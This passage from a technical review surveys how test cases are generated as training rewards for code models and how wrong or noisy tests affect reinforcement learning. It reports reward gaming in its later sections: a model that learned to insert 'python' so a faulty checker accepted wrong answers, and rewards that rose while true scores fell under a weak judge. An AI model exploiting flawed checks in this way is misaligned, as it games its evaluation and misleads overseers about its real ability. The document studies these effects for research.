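Some of the results fit this explanation. After training, the 14-billion-parameter model's tests were about as accurate on Codeforces as on LiveCodeBench, although on a single try it solved only 12.1% of the Codeforces problems and 40.5% of those in LiveCodeBench. The paper's sample tests from this model are also small, with lists of four to ten numbers. But a small input can still be revealing, and Wang and colleagues do not print any tests from before training for comparison.

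Best-of-N selection indirectly checks whether the tests are revealing, because tests with easy inputs should be less useful for choosing between programs. The table shows how many percentage points the 14-billion-parameter model gained over a single try when it used 16 of its own tests to choose among 16 of its own programs.

| Benchmark | Gain before training | Gain after training |
|---|---|---|
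| MBPP | 6.9 | 9.7 |
| LiveBench | 15.3 | 12.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 11.6 | 10.0 |
| CodeContests | 7.8 | 12.3 |
| Codeforces | 5.2 | 13.8 |

The gains grew on three benchmarks but shrank on LiveBench and LiveCodeBench, where output accuracy had more than doubled. Easier inputs could explain the smaller gains, but so could the model's improved programs, which left fewer mistakes for selection to correct.

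Lee, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *Learning to Generate Unit Test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this problem by comparing test writers on the same programs. They used each writer's tests to choose among 32 programs by Qwen3-8B for each LiveCodeBench problem. The chosen program was correct 44.0% of the time with tests from an untrained 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, 47.7% with tests from the same model after CURE training, and 52.4% with their own method, UTRL. CURE therefore made the tests more useful, but by much less than its rise in accuracy on this benchmark, from 28.6% to 57.7%, might suggest.

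A more direct check would be to have the untrained model work out the outputs for the trained model's inputs. If it did nearly as well, easier inputs would explain most of the gain. Wang and colleagues do not report this experiment. Xu and colleagues trained models with another method, then tested them on LiveCodeBench's output prediction task, which supplies the inputs. Training made the models more accurate there too, so it can improve how well a model works out outputs, as well as its choice of inputs.

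### Correctness first, then counterexamples

Test Cases Scaling, a method developed by Xu and colleagues, also trains one model to write both programs and tests. The model writes each test from the problem and one of its own recent programs, which may contain errors. The researchers check the test against a reference solution.

Training has two stages. In the first, a test gets a reward of 1 if the reference solution returns the test's expected output and 0 otherwise. Tests copied from the problem statement get no reward. The second stage begins once about 75% of the tests in the training batches are correct. In this stage, the model sees only incorrect programs, and a test gets a reward of 1 only if the reference solution passes it and the incorrect program fails it.

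The order matters because weak models rarely write tests that meet both conditions. When the researchers used the second reward from the start, almost every test earned 0 for a long time, which left GRPO with little to learn from. The first stage teaches the model to write enough correct tests that the second stage has something to reinforce.

Stopping training after the first stage made the tests less useful. A 7-billion-parameter model chose among 16 of its own programs for each contest problem in TACO. After the first stage alone, adding its own tests to an official one improved its success rate by only 0.9 points, from 35.8% to 36.7%. After both stages, adding its tests improved the rate by 3.1 points, from 36.3% to 39.4%.

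The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model in several ways to separate the effects of better tests from those of better programs. The table shows how often each version's programs were correct on a single try and when selected using its own tests.

| Training | TACO, single try | TACO, with selection | LiveCodeBench, single try | LiveCodeBench, with selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.63% | 5.78% | 14.38% | 22.00% |
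| Programs only | 11.16% | 11.92% | 18.53% | 21.05% |
| Tests only | 7.85% | 15.35% | 15.95% | 23.26% |
| Both | 12.31% | 20.52% | 20.63% | 27.47% |

On TACO, selection added almost nothing before training and about 8 points after the model was trained on both tasks. Better programs do not explain this gain, because the model trained only on programs did nearly as well on a single try but gained less than a point from selection.

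The results on LiveCodeBench are less clear. Selection improved the untrained model's score by 7.6 points, slightly more than the 6.8 points it added after training on both tasks. The better comparison is again with the model trained only on programs, which gained 2.5 points. As that model's programs improved, its tests apparently became less useful for telling them apart, and training on tests as well prevented this.

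Imitation gave part of the same benefit. The researchers had a 32-billion-parameter model write correct programs and revealing tests, and trained the small model to copy them. The small model then solved 9.43% of TACO problems on a single try and 15.12% with selection.

All these rewards check only the finished test, so they can reinforce bad reasoning that happens to reach the right output. Xu and colleagues give an example from a card game between Takahashi and Aoki. A player puts down a card and may then take a card with a smaller number from the table. The player who cannot move loses. The model gave Takahashi the cards 2 and 3 and Aoki the card 1, with 4 and 5 already on the table. In its derivation, Takahashi plays the 2, Aoki plays the 1, and Aoki then takes the 2, which breaks the rules because 2 is not smaller than 1. The derivation also leaves out that Aoki would then have a card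 left to play, but it still reaches the correct result, that Takahashi wins.

Takahashi does win, because Aoki cannot take any card and has none left after playing the 1. The test was also useful, since three of the model's 32 programs had passed all the public tests and this one eliminated the two that were wrong. But with only two possible outcomes, a faulty derivation will often give the right answer by luck. If training rewards that derivation, the model may learn to reason the same way about other inputs, where the answer could be wrong.

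### Training two models against each other

Lee and colleagues train one model to write programs and another to write tests. They also need a reference solution for each problem, but they argue that solutions are easier to find than the trusted tests that CURE requires. In UTRL, the test-writing model writes a set of 12 tests, reasoning about the input and output before each one.

The reward for each set of tests has two parts, discrimination and validity. For the discrimination reward, the researchers remove any tests that the reference solution fails, run the rest on eight programs by the other model, and calculate the share of programs that fail at least one test. The validity reward is the share of tests that the reference solution passes. If the set has fewer than 12 tests, the missing ones count as invalid. Without this rule, the model ended up writing only a few trivial tests.

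The researchers tried different weights for the two parts, and used the resulting tests to choose among programs by two models:

| Weight of discrimination | Valid tests | Correct selections, Qwen3-4B programs | Correct selections, Qwen3-8B programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64.3% | 12.4% | 13.1% |
| 85% | 57.2% | 13.7% | 13.8% |
| 100% | 49.7% | 12.3% | 11.5% |

Training does not remove the trade-off between correct tests and revealing ones. The most accurate tests were not the best for selection, but ignoring accuracy gave even worse results. The differences are small, so the best weight on accuracy could vary with the model and the problems.

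With a weight of 85%, full training made a 4-billion-parameter model a better test writer than GPT-4.1. For each TACO problem, the researchers used the trained model's tests to choose among 32 programs written by Qwen3-8B, and the chosen program was correct 14.9% of the time. This compares with 9.8% using tests from the same model before training, 13.3% using tests from GPT-4.1 and 20.3% using the official tests.

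The two models take turns training. After the program writer trained, the share of its programs that the tests caught fell from 62.6% to 37.5%. More training for the test writer raised it to 44.7%, but a third round brought no notable improvement.

Lee and colleagues also trained one model to imitate official tests without any reasoning, and another to imitate tests by Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning before each output. The second model ranked programs more like the official tests did, but it was worse at picking out the best program. Because the tests came from different sources, the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning. The researchers suspect that Gemini's tests were less revealing than the official ones.

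### Tests for whole repositories

Writing tests for a large software project is harder, because the model has to understand the existing code and make its test run within the project. In *ExecCritic*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B to write tests from bug reports. They counted a test as successful if it failed on the buggy version, which shows that it is revealing, and passed on the official fix, which shows that it is consistent with a correct program.

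The model first learned from 5,000 examples generated by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a stronger model. This raised its success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in Python projects, from 22.2% to 39.6%. Doubling the number of examples brought no further gain. Reinforcement learning then raised the rate to 62.2%, still below GPT-5.6-sol's 87.8%. During this stage, a test received a positive reward only if it succeeded, and a larger one if it also distinguished correct from incorrect attempts at fixing the bug.

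The type of examples seemed to matter. DeepSeek's examples included its reasoning. With examples from GPT-5.6-sol that had no reasoning, the model reached 35.4% after imitation and only 36.2% after reinforcement learning. Visible reasoning may have helped the model improve more during reinforcement learning, but the two sets of examples also came from different models.

Tao and colleagues then gave tests from different sources to another copy of the original model, whose task was to fix the bugs:

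| Source of tests | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| No tests | 61.2% |
| Model before training | 57.3% |
| Model after training | 64.1% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 65.3% |
| Official tests | 69.4% |

Using tests from the untrained model was worse than using no tests. The researchers had discarded any test that passed on the buggy version, but a test can also fail on that version because it expects the wrong behavior. An agent that changes its program to pass such a test may undo a correct fix.

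## When should running code supply the expected output?

If a trusted solution exists, running it is nearly always the better way to get the expected output. A computer doesn't make arithmetic mistakes or skip cases, and it can process inputs far too long for a model to work through. The model then only has to supply the inputs. Inputs that break the rules and questions with more than one right answer remain a problem. Without a trusted solution, the choice is harder because a bug in the program that computes the outputs can put wrong answers into the tests.

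### Tests built on human solutions

He, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *HARDTESTGEN*, collected about 47,100 problems from 13 programming websites. They set aside those without a human-written solution and those that did not use plain text input and output, which left 32,500. GPT-4o then helped them build a dataset of tests called HardTests:

1. GPT-4o writes ten small inputs directly, each no longer than 300 characters.
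2. It writes a program that generates random inputs within the problem's limits. If the answers fall into categories, such as yes and no, it writes a separate generator for each category, so that a program that always prints "No" cannot pass.
3. It describes flawed programs that someone might write, and writes generators for inputs on which they would fail or run too slowly.
4. It writes a validator, a function that checks whether an input obeys the problem's rules. The researchers discard inputs that fail the check.
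5. The researchers run up to eight human solutions on the remaining inputs. If two solutions give equivalent outputs on more than 90% of them, the inputs and the agreed outputs become the tests.

The third step matters most for slow programs. In one problem, the input is the heights of up to 100,000 squares in a row, and the output is the number of moves in the longest walk to the right that never goes uphill. A slow program simulates the walk from every square. On random heights, most walks end almost at once, so the program finishes in time. GPT-4o wrote a generator that makes every square lower than the one before it, so every walk continues to the end of the row and the program needs about five billion steps. A model could easily work out the expected output, 99,999, but writing out the input would take hundreds of thousands of tokens.

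The method produced tests for 81.9% of the 32,500 problems. It failed on 6.6% because all the supposedly correct solutions were wrong, on 5.9% because the agreement rule eliminated every output, and on 3.7% because GPT-4o produced no valid input. Counting the problems set aside at the start, about 56% of the original collection got tests.

He et al. measured the tests by precision, the share of accepted programs that are correct, and recall, the share of correct programs that the tests accept. Recall is 100% minus the false negative rate. They compared HardTests with the tests in two older datasets, TACO and CodeContests, using model-written programs for 1,253 problems and human-written programs for 800.

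| Programs written by | TACO, precision / recall | CodeContests, precision / recall | HardTests, precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 61.0% / 79.0% | 51.6% / 86.0% | 79.2% / 91.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 70.2% / 78.9% | 61.8% / 89.6% | 81.5% / 95.4% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% / 75.4% | 84.7% / 89.0% | 93.2% / 96.5% |
| People | 81.5% / 80.8% | 77.9% / 86.3% | 79.1% / 93.0% |

Precision rose by an average of 11.2 percentage points across these eight comparisons, and recall by 11.0. The gain in precision came from the model-written programs. HardTests was slightly less precise than TACO on programs written by people.

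TACO's expected outputs also came from running solutions, yet its tests rejected about a fifth of the correct programs, partly because of how they compare outputs. One problem asks for the quotient of two numbers to within 0.001. TACO's tests rejected a correct program that printed ten decimal places because its text did not exactly match the expected output.

The researchers also tried HardTests with only the ten short inputs from the first step. For programs by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, precision fell from 79.2% to 42.4%, while recall barely changed. The expected outputs still came from the same human solutions, so the difference was due to the inputs. Even if a model worked out every output perfectly, tests small enough to work through would miss many wrong programs, at least in contests where speed counts. About 30% of the models' wrong programs failed because they were too slow.

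### Keeping invalid inputs out

Even a trusted solution can return a meaningless output if the input breaks the problem's rules. To build CodeContests+, Wang and colleagues had a model write a validator for each problem and ran them on the 1.18 million generated tests in the original CodeContests. Only 67.1% of the tests passed. Those tests came from mutation, which makes small random changes to existing inputs and can easily break a rule that links several numbers.

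The researchers ran 1.72 million real contest submissions for 10,166 problems. On more than 4,000 of these problems, the original tests rejected at least 90% of the correct submissions. The researchers attribute this to invalid inputs and to tests that accept only one of several right answers. The new tests accepted at least 90% of correct submissions and rejected at least 90% of wrong ones on almost twice as many problems as the original tests did.

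Validators can have bugs too. Wang and colleagues run each one on the sample inputs from the problem statement, which exposes validators that reject valid inputs, but they have no automatic way to find a rule that the model overlooked. One validator printed in their paper is for a map-coloring problem in which countries must not overlap. It checks for corners of one country inside another and for borders that cross. It would accept two identical countries in the same place, because their corners and borders coincide.

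In *Klear-CodeTest*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2025) rely on agreement between two known solutions instead of validators. A model writes programs that generate 80 ordinary inputs and 20 unusual ones. The researchers run both solutions on each input, within the problem's time and memory limits, and keep the input only if the outputs match. When inputs fail, they send the error messages back to the model, which gets up to three rounds of corrections. The final dataset has 27,965 problems with an average of 86 tests each.

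Requiring two programs to agree on the output can remove an invalid input even if nobody thought to check the rule it breaks, since the programs will often handle it differently. If they produce the same output, a validator can still reject the input, as long as the model noticed the rule. HardTests uses both checks, which seems safer.

It is hard to say how well the agreement check works on its own. Fu and colleagues report that their tests accepted 91.4% of correct programs and rejected 87.8% of wrong ones, compared with 89.1% and 84.3% for the generated tests in CodeContests. However, they counted a program as correct only if it passed all the available tests, including their own, so their tests should have accepted 100% of correct programs. They do not explain the discrepancy.

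### Checking the output instead of predicting it

About a quarter of the problems on Codeforces have more than one right answer. Running a solution gives only one of them, so the test needs a checker, a program that reads the input and a candidate's output and checks whether the output is acceptable. Suppose the task is to order jobs so that each comes after the jobs it depends on. With 20 jobs there could be up to 20! valid orders, more than two quintillion. A checker can accept any of them without listing them all, by confirming that every job appears once and after the jobs it depends on.

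Models often get checkers wrong. Fu and colleagues had a model write checkers for 700 problems, and counted a checker as valid if more than 95% of the tests for its problem passed. At first, 334 checkers met this standard. After the model reviewed and corrected them, 426 did, which left 39% of the problems without a valid checker.

Some checkers need no expected output. *Solvita* (2026), a system for solving contest problems, instructs the model to write a checker that verifies the output without comparing it with a reference. *AutoCode* (2025) also covers interactive problems, in which a program exchanges messages with the judge's interactor, a second program that also gives the verdict.

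*HarnessLLM* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to finding bugs when no trusted solution is available. Given a problem and a possibly faulty program, the model writes a "harness" of input generators and one function that checks outputs. That function can compare the program's output with a fixed expected output or with the output of a simple brute-force program. It can also test a property, such as whether a sorting program's output is in order and contains the same numbers as the input. The prompt includes the instruction "When exact outputs are hard to predict, avoid asserting them."

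Without training, this did not work reliably. On Codeforces problems, 33.9% of the harnesses written by Qwen3-32B rejected the correct program, compared with 21.6% of its input-output pairs. The researchers then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, once to write harnesses and once to write pairs, using correct programs to decide the rewards. After training, harnesses did slightly better than pairs, and the gap grew with the number of tests. The table shows results for 100 faulty programs from Codeforces. A set of tests finds a bug only if the faulty program fails at least one test and the correct program passes them all.

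| Tests per program | Pairs: correct program rejected | Pairs: bug found | Harness: correct program rejected | Harness: bug found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.2% | 75.6% | 16.1% | 76.9% |
| 5 | 34.8% | 63.8% | 16.1% | 77.4% |
| 20 | 56.0% | 44.0% | 16.4% | 77.1% |

Each extra pair adds a chance of a wrong output. A harness uses the same checking function for every input, so extra inputs do no harm if that function is right. This measure penalizes pairs more than counting passes would, because a few wrong outputs matter less in a count. Liu and colleagues also tried choosing, from eight programs, the one that passed the most tests, with five tests written for each program. Harnesses then did better than pairs on programs by Qwen3-32B (72.1% against 68.0%) but slightly worse on programs by Qwen3-4B (61.0% against 61.9%).

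A property is also weaker than an exact answer unless it captures the whole task. In the leap-year example, every leap year must be divisible by 4. Both faulty programs satisfy that property on every input, so a harness that checked only that property would miss both bugs.

### When the solution is also model-written

Suppose the expected outputs come from program B in the leap-year example, a model-written program that omits the rule for years divisible by 400. B is right for 399 years out of 400, so its tests have an output accuracy of 99.75%. But the test for 2000 expects False, so the correct program fails it, while B and any program with the same bug pass.

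More tests make this worse if the reward requires passing them all. A suite of 100 random years has about a 22% chance of including a year divisible by 400, and a suite of 1,000 has a 92% chance. A generator designed to produce edge cases will probably include such a year immediately. Voting can correct some slips in derivations but not B's error, because B gives the same wrong output on every run.

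One way to reduce the risk is to ask for a simpler program. He et al. had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write a brute-force solution for each problem, which tries every possibility and so is slow but easier to get right. One problem involves two rows of cards with wild cards that can each stand for any of seven letters. The model could not solve it efficiently, but its brute-force program gave correct outputs for small inputs. The inputs have to stay small because ten wild cards already allow about 282 million combinations of letters.

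Claude wrote ten small edge cases per problem, and its brute-force program computed the outputs. An eleventh test used the largest permitted input and had no expected output, so a program passed if it finished in time. The researchers compared these tests with those from AceCoder, a method in which the same model writes 20 inputs and outputs directly. AceCoder then discards any test that a solution by another model fails.

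| Method | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Brute-force program supplies outputs | 17.7% | 2.2% |
| Model writes outputs directly, then filters tests | 32.5% | 2.6% |

The two methods rejected about the same share of correct programs, so running code mainly helped by allowing harder tests. AceCoder's tests for one problem had menus of at most five dishes, although the problem allowed up to 100,000. He et al. suggest that the model mostly writes simple cases when it must also supply the output, and that filtering then removes many of the harder cases it does write. The comparison covers 165 problems from one website, AtCoder, and does not include outputs that a model derived step by step.

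Luo and colleagues, by contrast, found that a smaller share of DeepSeek-V3's tests were valid when it wrote a slow program to compute the outputs than when it wrote the outputs directly. Their method did not have the same filters, and their problems may have been harder. A brute-force program avoids the need for a clever algorithm, but it does not help if the model has misread the problem.

### Writing tests after seeing faulty code

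A model can also copy a faulty program's mistakes just by reading it before writing tests. Konstantinou and colleagues measured this effect in five models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini.

Each model wrote ten solutions for every problem in three sets of Python exercises. The researchers kept programs that ran but returned wrong outputs and failed at most half of the official tests. If several remained for a problem, they chose the one that failed the fewest. The remaining bugs were therefore hard to detect, and the same model had made them when solving the problem. A generated test detected a bug if the faulty program failed it and the reference solution passed.

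The models detected about 25% of the bugs when they wrote tests from the task description alone, but only about 14% when they wrote tests later in the same conversation as the faulty program. Every model did worse with the faulty program in the conversation, by between 8 and 18 percentage points. Giving a model the description and the code in a fresh conversation had a similar effect, so the long conversation was not the only cause. Even deliberately vague task descriptions worked better than a description with the code.

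Even with chain-of-thought prompting, the models' bug detection rates were 10 to 26 percentage points lower than with the description alone. But these prompts also included the faulty code and asked the model to reason about how the implementation should behave. The study did not test the same prompt with only the description, so it does not show that deriving outputs from a problem statement fails. GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 had their built-in reasoning switched on throughout, so they may well have derived many of the outputs in the tests that worked best.

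The study did not measure output accuracy directly, but it did measure how often a test's input made the faulty program behave differently from the reference solution, whether or not the expected output was right. Tests written from the description alone often had the lowest rate, yet they detected the most bugs. Models given the code apparently chose inputs that were at least as likely to expose the bug, but more often paired them with wrong outputs.

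### Derivation and execution compared

| | Derivation | Running a trusted solution | Running a model-written solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Often thousands of tokens per test | A few programs per problem, then very little per test | The same, plus writing the solution |
| Input size | Small enough to work through | Up to the problem's limits | Small if the solution uses brute force |
| Trusted reference needed | No | Yes | No |
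| Typical errors | Slips that vary between tests, and misreadings that recur | Invalid inputs, and right answers that the test does not accept | The solution's own bugs, on every input they affect |

HardTests cost an average of $0.23 per problem in GPT-4o fees and has about 39 tests per problem, or roughly 0.6 cents per test. Deriving 39 outputs would take about 285,000 tokens at the rate Qwen3-4B used them on Codeforces problems before CURE training. Qwen3-4B is much cheaper per token than GPT-4o, so the two methods may be closer in price than the token count suggests. But a generator can produce another hundred tests without calling a model again, while derivation uses about as many tokens for each additional test as for the first.

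When there is no trusted solution, the best way to get the expected output depends on whether the model is better at writing the program or at working through an example. In the CURE results, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was better at writing programs than tests on MBPP's simple problems, so running its programs looks better there. On Codeforces it was better at writing tests, which favors working through the example, although a brute-force program would probably be right more often than a full solution.

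A model can also combine reasoning with running code. The TestChain system by Li and Yuan lets a model run short pieces of code while it works out an output. Another option is to derive the outputs for a few small inputs by reasoning and compare them with a model-written program's outputs before using the program on large inputs. If the two outputs for an input differ, at least one is wrong. Matching outputs make the program more likely to be right, but the same model may have misread the problem both times.

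## How much reward error can training on code tolerate?

Some expected outputs will be wrong whether a model derives them or a program computes them. To find out how much this harms training, researchers have mostly taken correct test results and deliberately corrupted them. Models tolerate random corruption well. In one set of experiments, reversing all of a problem's test results a fifth of the times it came up lowered the final score by less than a point. But a wrong expected output, unlike random corruption, produces the same wrong verdicts every time the problem comes up.

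### Four ways to corrupt test results

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained the open model Qwen3 8B on 374 MBPP problems with three tests each. The model wrote 16 programs per problem and earned a pass-rate reward for each. The results for one problem form a grid, with a row for each program and a column for each test. The researchers turned passes into failures and failures into passes in four patterns:

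- **Individual results:** each cell flips separately.
- **Whole programs:** all the results in a row flip together.
- **Whole tests:** all the results in a column flip together.
- **Whole groups:** the entire grid flips.

They drew new flips each time a problem came up. Afterwards they scored the trained models on 90 other problems, using the correct results.

Most of the runs used whole-group flips. The table gives the average score late in training, where 1 would mean that every program passed all its tests.

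| Chance of a whole-group flip | Score | Change in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.890 | – | – |
| 10% | 0.884 | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
| 20% | 0.884 | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 30% | 0.870 | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | 0.806 | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |
| 50% | 0.355 | −53.5 | −107.3 to +0.3 |

The model scored 0.487 before training, so it kept nearly all of its improvement even with 30% flips. The intervals are wide, however, and the true loss at 20% could be almost 3 points. (Some later papers cite a tolerance of 15%, which comes from an earlier version of the study.)

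The other patterns show that the same amount of corruption can do very different amounts of harm. These are the best scores with a 10% chance of a flip:

| Pattern | Runs | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| No flips | 4 | 0.900 |
| Whole tests | 2 | 0.893 |
| Whole groups | 6 | 0.891 |
| Whole programs | 2 | 0.864 |
| Individual results | 2 | 0.854 |

Flipping individual results lowered scores by 4.6 points on this measure and by 3.2 points at the end of training. A second model, GLM4 9B, also did worse when the flips differed between programs than when they affected the whole group, though most of its scores come from a single run.

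### Why flipping a whole group does so little harm

In the earlier leap-year example, rewards of 1, 0 and 0 gave the three programs advantages of +1.41, −0.71 and −0.71. A whole-group flip changes the rewards to 0, 1 and 1. The mean rises from one third to two thirds and the standard deviation stays the same, so each advantage keeps its size but changes sign, giving −1.41, +0.71 and +0.71.

If A is the correct advantage and a flip happens with probability p, the average advantage is

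(1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A

The push toward correct programs is 0.6A at 20% noise and 0.4A at 30%, which is weaker but still in the right direction. It disappears at 50% and reverses above that. Training covered each problem about 33 times, so at 20% noise about 27 of those passes pushed the model in the right direction. The formula leaves out some details of training, such as GRPO's limit on how far one update can move the model.

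Flips that differ between programs can change the order within a group, and GRPO can then magnify the error. Suppose all 16 programs in a group are correct. Their rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero, and flipping a whole test or the whole group keeps them equal. But if individual results flip 10% of the time, a correct program keeps its perfect score only 73% of the time. Some of the 16 will score lower by chance, and GRPO divides by the group's small standard deviation, which turns these chance differences into full-sized advantages. The model then learns to prefer some correct programs to others for no reason. Such groups become more common as the model improves, which may explain part of the difference between the patterns. Plesner and colleagues caution that the algebra alone does not prove which pattern is better for training.

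### The signal factor J

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, combine the two kinds of error into one number:

J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

J is the chance that a correct program earns the reward minus the chance that a wrong one does. It is 1 for perfect tests, 0 when correct and wrong programs are equally likely to earn the reward, and negative when wrong programs are more likely to earn it. When both error rates equal p, J is 1 − 2p, the same factor as for whole-group flips. If the reward comes from a single test, J also equals μ, the average lead that a test gives a correct program over a wrong one.

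In their mathematical model of GRPO, the average advantage of correct programs exceeds that of wrong ones by J divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. Wrong programs therefore gradually die out if J is positive and take over if it is negative. A smaller positive J slows learning, so training with a J of 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps as with a J of 1. As long as J is positive, errors change the rate of learning but not where it ends up, which is what the paper's title refers to.

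They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems with all-or-nothing rewards, choosing at random, separately for each program, whether to flip its reward. The table gives the average of five runs for each setting.

| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Problems solved on first try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 12.8% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
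| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The results rank in the same order as J, and the model collapsed when J was only slightly negative. Training stopped after two passes through the problems, so the experiment does not show whether the noisy runs would eventually have caught up.

At the same J of 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. This difference probably depends on how hard the problems are, so it may not always favor generated tests, whose wrong expected outputs mostly cause false negatives. For a problem that the model solves 12.8% of the time, with groups of eight programs, the paper's assumptions imply that correct programs' advantage exceeds that of wrong programs by an average of 0.75 with false negatives only and 0.60 with false positives only. For a problem that it solves 87.2% of the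 time, the two figures swap. When most programs are wrong, false positives can reward many of them, while false negatives can affect only the few correct ones. The reverse is true on easy problems.

### Tests that keep accepting the same wrong programs

Both studies drew their errors at random. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) looked instead at errors that real tests make repeatedly. MBPP's original tests, about three per problem, accept certain wrong programs every time.

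Zhang trained two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 MBPP problems. One version's rewards came from the original tests, and the other's came from about 105 extra tests per problem. Everything else was the same, with five runs of 400 steps each. Zhang preregistered the main comparison, fixing the analysis before seeing the data.

The original tests gave 8.37 percentage points more reward during training. But on problems outside the training set, the model trained on the extra tests scored only 0.20 points higher, with a 95% upper bound of 0.75 points. The false positives inflated the training scores without doing much measurable harm to the model.

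Part of the reason is that a false positive earns the same reward as a correct program in the same group, so the update does not favor it over the correct one. In about 12% of the groups with at least one rewarded program, every rewarded program was a false positive, so the update favored wrong programs. Yet false positives stayed at about 15% of rewarded programs throughout training. Their share did not grow in longer runs of 800 steps with two other models either, although the results for one of them were too noisy to rule out a moderate increase. The models were already making the same mistakes before training, so they do not seem to have learned new ways to exploit the tests.

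This result is limited evidence that faulty rewards are harmless. Only about half of the false positives were wrong programs; in some of the others, the extra tests were at fault. The models were small, and training with either set of tests improved held-out MBPP scores by less than 3 points, so there was little improvement for faulty rewards to reduce. The study also covers false positives, while wrong expected outputs mostly cause correct programs to fail.

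### The structure of an error matters more than its rate

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey of 58 studies that the outcome of training depends on the kind of error, while the error rate mainly affects how long training takes. They call errors random if their probability depends only on whether the answer is correct. Such errors mostly slow learning, although they can lower the final score when training time is limited.

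The most dangerous errors are false positives that a model can learn to trigger. In one arithmetic experiment, a checker accepted any wrong answer containing the word "python", and the model's accuracy ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%. When a similar trigger worked only half the time, the model did not learn to use it.

Plesner and colleagues may have seen something similar when they had a model predict whether each test would pass instead of running the tests. The best score was 0.871 with Qwen3 30B as the judge and 0.704 with the smaller Qwen3 4B. With the smaller judge, rewards kept rising while the true score fell. Both judges correctly predicted more than 90% of passes, so the smaller one's main weakness was predicting passes for tests that failed. The researchers did only one run with each judge and did not establish that the model being trained was exploiting particular mistakes.

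A wrong expected output for one problem usually does not teach a model a trick that earns rewards on other problems, unless the test writer repeats the same kind of mistake. Gupta and Joshi put wrong reference answers in a third category, errors that a model cannot exploit, which either lower accuracy gradually or do limited harm.

Most of this evidence comes from similar models and tasks. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and most tasks were mathematical. Results for Qwen models can be misleading. Random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points on one mathematics benchmark, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, while other model families gained little or got worse with the same random rewards. Rad and colleagues found no such effect in their code experiments, where uninformative rewards improved Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.6 points.

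### How a wrong expected output differs from a flip

Of Plesner and colleagues' four patterns, the whole-test flip most resembles the effect of a wrong expected output. The two effects are identical on a single visit if the problem has only two possible outputs and every program returns one of them. They match less closely when many outputs are possible.

| Error | Programs that are right on the input | Programs that are wrong on the input | Next visit |
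|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-test flip | Fail | Pass | New random draw |
| Wrong output, yes-or-no problem | Fail | Pass | Same error |
| Wrong output, many possible outputs | Fail | Nearly all fail | Same error |

On a single visit, a flip is usually more harmful than a wrong expected output. A flip makes the test favor programs that are wrong on its input, whereas a wrong output that no program returns makes the test useless. Even so, with pass-rate rewards, flipping whole tests at a 10% rate lowered the best score by less than a point, though over only two runs.

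With an all-or-nothing reward, a useless test gives every program in the group zero, as in the earlier GRPO example. Plesner and colleagues tested a similar case in a side experiment, where each false negative or false positive affected a whole group at once. When only a false negative occurred, every program's test score became zero, so the group gave no information about which programs were correct. With a false negative rate of 50% and a false positive rate of 5%, this happened on half of all visits, yet the model's best score was 0.896. This was a single run, but it suggests that a model can lose the information from many visits without losing much accuracy.

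In that experiment, though, the model could learn from a problem on one visit even if it had learned nothing from it on the previous visit. If a problem's expected output is wrong, the model may learn nothing from it on any of the 33 visits.

An average J doesn't show this difference. In the earlier example of ten tests that are each 90% accurate, a correct program passes them all about 35% of the time. If wrong programs almost never pass, J is about 0.35, slightly higher than in the settings where Qwen2.5-3B still learned. But Rad and colleagues decided at random, separately for each correct program, whether to reward it, so a group with several correct programs often had at least one success to learn from. With wrong expected outputs, all the correct programs for a problem pass or fail together. About 35% of the problems would give perfect feedback, and the other 65% would never reward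 a correct program.

### Evidence from errors that stay in place

Mathematics is a closer comparison, because a wrong reference answer is also reused each time the model trains on that problem. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "inactive" wrong answers, which the model never produces, from "active" ones, which it sometimes does. As with wrong expected outputs in GRPO, an inactive answer wastes the model's attempts at the problem, and an active one rewards the mistake.

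Researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 problems and replaced some of the reference answers with text that the model was unlikely to write. Its average score on six mathematics benchmarks was 24.8 before training. It reached 44.5 with 10% of the answers replaced, 38.7 with 30% and 36.1 with 50%. When the model's most common answers replaced suspect references during training, the score at 50% rose to 44.9, so the wrong references probably caused most of the drop in score. This suggests that useless feedback does more harm when it always affects the same problems, although the tasks and models differ too much for a direct comparison with the MBPP results.

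Yang and colleagues also found that accuracy on the mislabeled problems rose about as fast as on the others early in training, but fell behind later. Learning from the correctly labeled problems evidently carried over to the mislabeled ones at first.

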